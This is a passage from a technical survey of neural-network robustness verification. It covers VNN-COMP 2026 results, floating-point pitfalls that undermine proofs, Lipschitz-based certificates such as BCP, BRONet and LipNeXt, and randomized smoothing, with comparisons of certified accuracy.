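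De Palma and colleagues also compared orders in which to try freeing the pixels. VeriX+ ranks them by how far each can lower the predicted class's own logit, whereas FaVeX uses the smallest margin over any rival. The separate-logit test and the dominance test differ in the same way. The results were mixed, even though the margin should be the better guide because it determines whether the class changes. On CIFAR-10 with 100 ReLUs, ranking by margin shortened explanations from 223 pixels to 204. On digits with the same number of ReLUs, explanations had 77 pixels with the VeriX+ order and 83 with the better of the two margin-based orders.

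The experiments do not show whether FAME or FaVeX is better, because they used different networks and values of ε. The two methods could be combined, with FAME quickly freeing most of the pixels and FaVeX testing the rest using branch and bound instead of Marabou.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition runs verification programs on equal-cost hardware with time limits. Thirteen programs took part in July 2026. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

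The main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks. The table shows the four programs that solved the most tasks, along with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting into cases. Wrong answers include violations reported without a valid counterexample.

| Program | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
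| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a GPU, solved 94% of the tasks. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting into cases therefore seems to matter far more for proofs than for counterexamples, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and has results for fewer sets of tasks.

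Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It came second overall, with no wrong answers on record.

The 94% does not mean these programs can verify almost any network. Nearly a third of the tasks use Casadio and colleagues' small sentence classifiers. Some other networks have more than 60 million parameters but only two to five inputs, so the region to check has few dimensions. The two networks in the vision transformer tasks have thousands of inputs but fewer than 80,000 parameters.

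Image classifiers from certified training remain hard to verify, even though that training is meant to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six such networks in which α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, reached no decision on 2,994 of 60,000 images (about 5%). The undecided share was 1.3% for the CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 but 14.3% for a wide network at ε = 2/255.

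These undecided images can affect how networks rank. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 60.28% for the wide network and 66.04% for a narrower one, with 6.58% of images undecided for the narrower network. If every undecided image were robust, the figures would be 74.61% and 72.62%, so the wide network may be more robust.

The wrong answers show that a proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Agate had the most, with 955, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug. The organisers hope that competitors will eventually have to supply proofs that another program can check, so that the proofs are easier to trust.

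### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

A correct proof about real numbers may also not apply to the deployed network, which computes with floating-point numbers. These have limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The answer is 0 in single precision, because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, and 1 in double precision.

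Floating-point rounding can make the dominance test give the wrong result even when the head is linear. Suppose A's logit is the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 and B's logit is 0.5. In exact arithmetic A leads by 0.5, so the test passes. In single precision, adding from left to right gives 0 for A, so the program predicts B. Combining the two large numbers first gives 1, so the program predicts A.

Few networks contain such extreme weights by accident, but someone could put them there deliberately. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the calculation, and every verifier they tested missed some of the harmful behaviour.

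Many verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For example, the verifier in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), a paper on control systems, treats the stored weights as exact real numbers and widens the result of each operation to the neighbouring floating-point values. The resulting bounds contain the exact answer, but the deployed program may compute a different one.

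Szász and colleagues prove that such intervals also contain the deployed network's result if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. But many parallel systems change the order from one run to the next, and intervals based on one order can miss results that another order produces.

Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, is another option. Szász and colleagues note that its rounding error has a known limit, so a verifier can include it in the bounds. But reasoning exactly about rounding can take a lot of computation. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that memory polynomial in the size of the problem is enough for verification when a floating-point format has a fixed exponent width, but leaves the general case open.

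Software verifiers can also check the network's program code directly, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight existing software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic setting, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

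Rounding causes problems for counterexamples too. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample could overturn another program's proof only if it worked with no tolerance in one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If its inputs were valid but its outputs missed the requirement by up to 0.0001, the program that submitted it still received its points, but it did not count against the proof.

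For a linear head, a remedy that takes less computation is to require a larger margin. The rounding error in a logit is at most about n × u × S, whatever the order of the additions, where n is the number of terms, S is the sum of their absolute values, and u is 2^−24 in single precision. With 512 terms between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.016 per logit, so a margin above roughly 0.03 is safe if the feature intervals also allow for rounding in the earlier layers. For the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the bound is about 6, so A's lead of 0.5 fails this stricter test.

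## Bounding how far the feature vector can move

Most of the guarantees so far start from a separate interval for each feature. Another approach limits how far the whole feature vector can move. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A Lipschitz constant bounds how far the feature vector can move. If the layers before the head have Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by at most ε moves the feature vector at most Lε from its observed value. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) combined such constants with the observed margins to certify large networks quickly.

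### The smallest margin over a ball

When the feature vector moves by v, the margin of c over k changes by Σ_j d_j v_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the length of d times the length of v, in either direction. Since d is the difference between the two weight rows,

smallest margin = observed margin − L × ε × ‖w_c − w_k‖

where ‖ ‖ means Euclidean length. The margin reaches this value when the vector moves the full distance Lε directly against d. The formula is therefore exact for the ball.

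When every interval has radius ρ, the box formula subtracts ρ × Σ_j |d_j|, while a ball of radius ρ subtracts ρ × √(Σ_j d_j²). With n features, the first amount can be up to √n times the second. A corner of the box, where every feature has moved by ρ, is √n × ρ from the centre.

Suppose a head has 100 features, each with a weight difference of 0.1, and the observed margin is 2. The vector of weight differences, d, has length 1, and the absolute values of its entries add up to 10. If the feature vector can move a distance of up to 0.5, the smallest margin in that ball is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The smallest box around the ball lets every feature move by 0.5 at once, so the smallest margin in the box is 2 − 5 = −3.

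The box can give a better bound than the ball when the features have unequal ranges. Suppose the first feature can move by up to 3 and each of the other 99 by up to 0.05. A ball around the observed vector then needs a radius of at least 3, so the smallest margin over the ball is at most 2 − 3 = −1. The smallest margin over the box is 2 − 0.3 − 0.495 = 1.205.

Bounding each logit separately gives a looser result here too. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) first add the Lipschitz constants of the two logits, then give a tighter version that bounds the difference between the logits directly. For A and C in the three-class example, the lengths of the weight rows add up to 7.63, but the difference between the rows has a length of only 3.16.

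### Finding a small enough constant

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. The constant is 1 for ReLU, and for a linear layer it is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. The product can be far larger than the network's actual constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks.

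A large margin guarantees little unless L is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary network, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, so no smaller change could alter its prediction.

A global constant covers all inputs, so a program can compute it once. A local constant covers only the region around one input and is never larger than the global one, but the program must compute it again for each new input. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants can certify a finite set of points, some other classifier can certify the same points with a global constant. They acknowledge that training may not find that classifier.

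### Carrying a box and a ball through the network

Lee, Lee and Park (2020), in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, combine the two regions in a method called box constraint propagation (BCP). It works as follows:

- The ball's radius starts at ε, and each layer multiplies it by that layer's Lipschitz constant.
- For the box, BCP computes one set of intervals with the IBP rules and another from the ball. In a linear layer, the ball gives each neuron a radius equal to the length of its weight row times the ball's radius. BCP keeps the overlap of the two sets.
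- At the last hidden layer, it finds the smallest margin over each rival among the vectors that lie in both the box and the ball.

The printed formula for the overlap takes the larger upper end and the smaller lower end of each pair of intervals. The resulting box contains both originals, so it is sound but no tighter than either. The formula should take the smaller upper end and the larger lower end.

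The earlier two-pixel network shows why both regions are useful. Suppose both pixels start at 0.5 and can change by a total Euclidean distance of up to 0.1. The first layer has a spectral norm of 7.81, so the features lie in a ball of radius 0.78 around (3, 0). The box limits h_1 to [2.28, 3.72] and h_2 to [0, 0.71].

| Region | A's smallest lead over B | A's smallest lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1.90 | −0.47 |
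| Box | 1.57 | 1.28 |
| Both | 1.90 | 1.28 |

BCP finds these minima without a general solver. Against C, it starts at the ball's worst point, (3.25, −0.74). Since h_2 cannot be negative, it sets h_2 to 0 and moves h_1 further until the vector is again 0.78 from the centre, at (3.78, 0). That point is outside the box, so it sets h_1 to 3.72 and stops. Lee and colleagues prove that BCP takes fewer rounds than there are features.

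They trained networks with BCP and compared the results with those of three other methods. CAP is the method by Wong and colleagues mentioned earlier, and LMT is Tsuzuku and colleagues' method, which uses only the ball. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The limits on the input change are measured in Euclidean distance.

| Images, limit and network | CAP | LMT | IBP | BCP |
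|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58, seven layers | 88.39 / 43.95 | 86.48 / 40.55 | not reported | 92.41 / 47.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255, seven layers | 60.14 / 50.29 | 56.49 / 37.20 | 34.50 / 24.39 | 63.88 / 49.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255, eight layers | 60.10 / 50.87 | 63.05 / 38.11 | 32.96 / 23.42 | 65.72 / 51.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255, wide residual network | 60.70 / 51.63 | 61.33 / 33.35 | not reported | 64.79 / 50.33 |

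BCP had the best ordinary accuracy in every row, but CAP had slightly better certified accuracy in two of the three CIFAR-10 rows. BCP was much faster, taking 53 seconds for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data on the seven-layer network, compared with 645 for CAP. BCP reached 20.08% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, where CAP was too computationally demanding to run.

In the trained networks, adding the box reduced the calculated worst-case fall in the margins by an average of 55.4% on MNIST, 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on Tiny ImageNet. A year later, Leino and colleagues improved certified accuracy without a tighter region, reaching 63% on MNIST at the same limit of 1.58 with only global Lipschitz constants. Their training adds an extra class that scores highest whenever the margin is too small to certify, so the network learns to produce margins large enough for its own Lipschitz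 bound.

### The best Lipschitz certificates of 2025 and 2026

Recent networks set the constant in advance by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the layer constants is 1 at any depth. Most use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The difference between two logits can change at most √2 times as fast as the input, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. A margin of 0.2 is just enough to certify a radius of 36/255.

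*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRONet. Its layers use the matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is orthogonal for any V with linearly independent columns. Some earlier designs approximated orthogonal matrices iteratively, and stopping too soon could leave a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) introduce LipNeXt, which has the highest certified accuracy in most of their comparisons. Its training algorithm updates the orthogonal matrices directly. To combine information from different parts of an image, the network shifts some features to neighbouring positions, which also preserves length. It cannot use the standard attention layers of transformers because their Lipschitz constant is infinite.

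The table lists ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. "Extra images" means the training data included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Images and Euclidean limit | BRO layers | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 81.6 / 70.6 | 85.0 / 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255, extra images | 87.2 / 78.3 | 92.7 / 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 45.5 / 35.0 |
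| ImageNet, 36/255 | 49.3 / 37.6 | 57.0 / 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 36/255, extra images | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| ImageNet, 1 | not reported | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Size accounts for much of LipNeXt's lead. The LipNeXt networks in the table have between 256 million and 2 billion parameters, while the networks with BRO layers have at most 86 million. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 71.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 0.6 points more than BRONet. Extra images made a larger difference, raising the certified accuracy of networks with BRO layers by 7.7 points.

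Hu and colleagues claim a lead of 3 points on ImageNet at 36/255, but their best network, trained without extra images, is only 0.5 points ahead of the BRONet trained with extra images. At a limit of 1, it scored about 8 points higher than an earlier Lipschitz network's 14.2%. On CIFAR-10 at 108/255 without extra images, the older AOL network did better, with 49.0% certified accuracy against LipNeXt's best of 45.9%. However, AOL's ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%.

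These certificates are deterministic, but an error in L can make them false. BCP and the method of Leino and colleagues both estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic.

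Such errors have produced false certificates. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) built a certifier and proved its code correct. They also found exploitable flaws in Leino and colleagues' program. In one demonstration, that program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although harmful changes existed within that radius.

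Floating-point rounding can also invalidate these certificates. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to certificates from a verified program that used exact arithmetic. Rounding can make a network's output jump, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs.

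### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no access to a network's features or weights. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, rather than to the original network.

If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the certified Euclidean radius is

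radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common class and the runner-up under the noise. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. Once converted by Φ⁻¹, each class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of input distance, for any original network. The difference between two classes' converted values therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the observed difference by this rate gives the radius.

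Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a typical network, so the program estimates them from votes. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the version used in practice, which uses a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius for a given image, or up to ten errors on average across 10,000 images.

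The number of votes also limits the radius. If all 100,000 votes go to one class, the 99.9% lower bound on p_A is about 0.99993, and the largest radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. Ordinary networks do poorly on noisy images, so researchers commonly train the original network on them as well, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains.

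The main drawback of randomized smoothing is the amount of computation it needs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, whereas a Lipschitz network needs one ordinary pass. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. That is a strict standard, since the flaws in Lipschitz certifiers can also produce false certificates, at an unknown rate.

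### Why the scores need separate rankings

The methods cover different changes to the input, and smoothing also certifies a different classifier.

| Method | Changes covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| IBP and AD-CERT, as tested earlier | Every pixel value by up to ε | Deterministic, for the network |
| BCP, BRONet and LipNeXt, as tested here | Total Euclidean distance up to ε | Deterministic, for the network |
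| Smoothing with Gaussian noise | Total Euclidean distance up to the radius | With stated confidence, for the smoothed classifier |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. A Euclidean limit of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36/255, or all of them by 0.65/255 each. A limit of 2/255 per value doesn't allow one value to change by 36/255, but it allows all of them to change by 2/255 each, which is a Euclidean distance of 111/255. Each limit allows changes that the other doesn't, so we can't tell which network is more robust by comparing LipNeXt's 73.2% at the first limit with AD-CERT's 65.08% at the second.

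The same difference probably explains IBP's poor results in Lee and colleagues' comparison. To cover every change of Euclidean length up to 36/255, IBP has to start from a box in which each pixel value can vary by 36/255. The corners of that box are 55 times as far from the image as the Euclidean limit allows.

BCP can also certify a limit of ε per pixel value by starting from a ball of radius √N × ε, where N is the number of values. Lee and colleagues report that it then performs about as well as IBP. Researchers have extended smoothing to other distances and to geometric changes such as rotations. Any report of a score should therefore include the type of change and its limit, and for smoothing also the confidence level and the number of votes.
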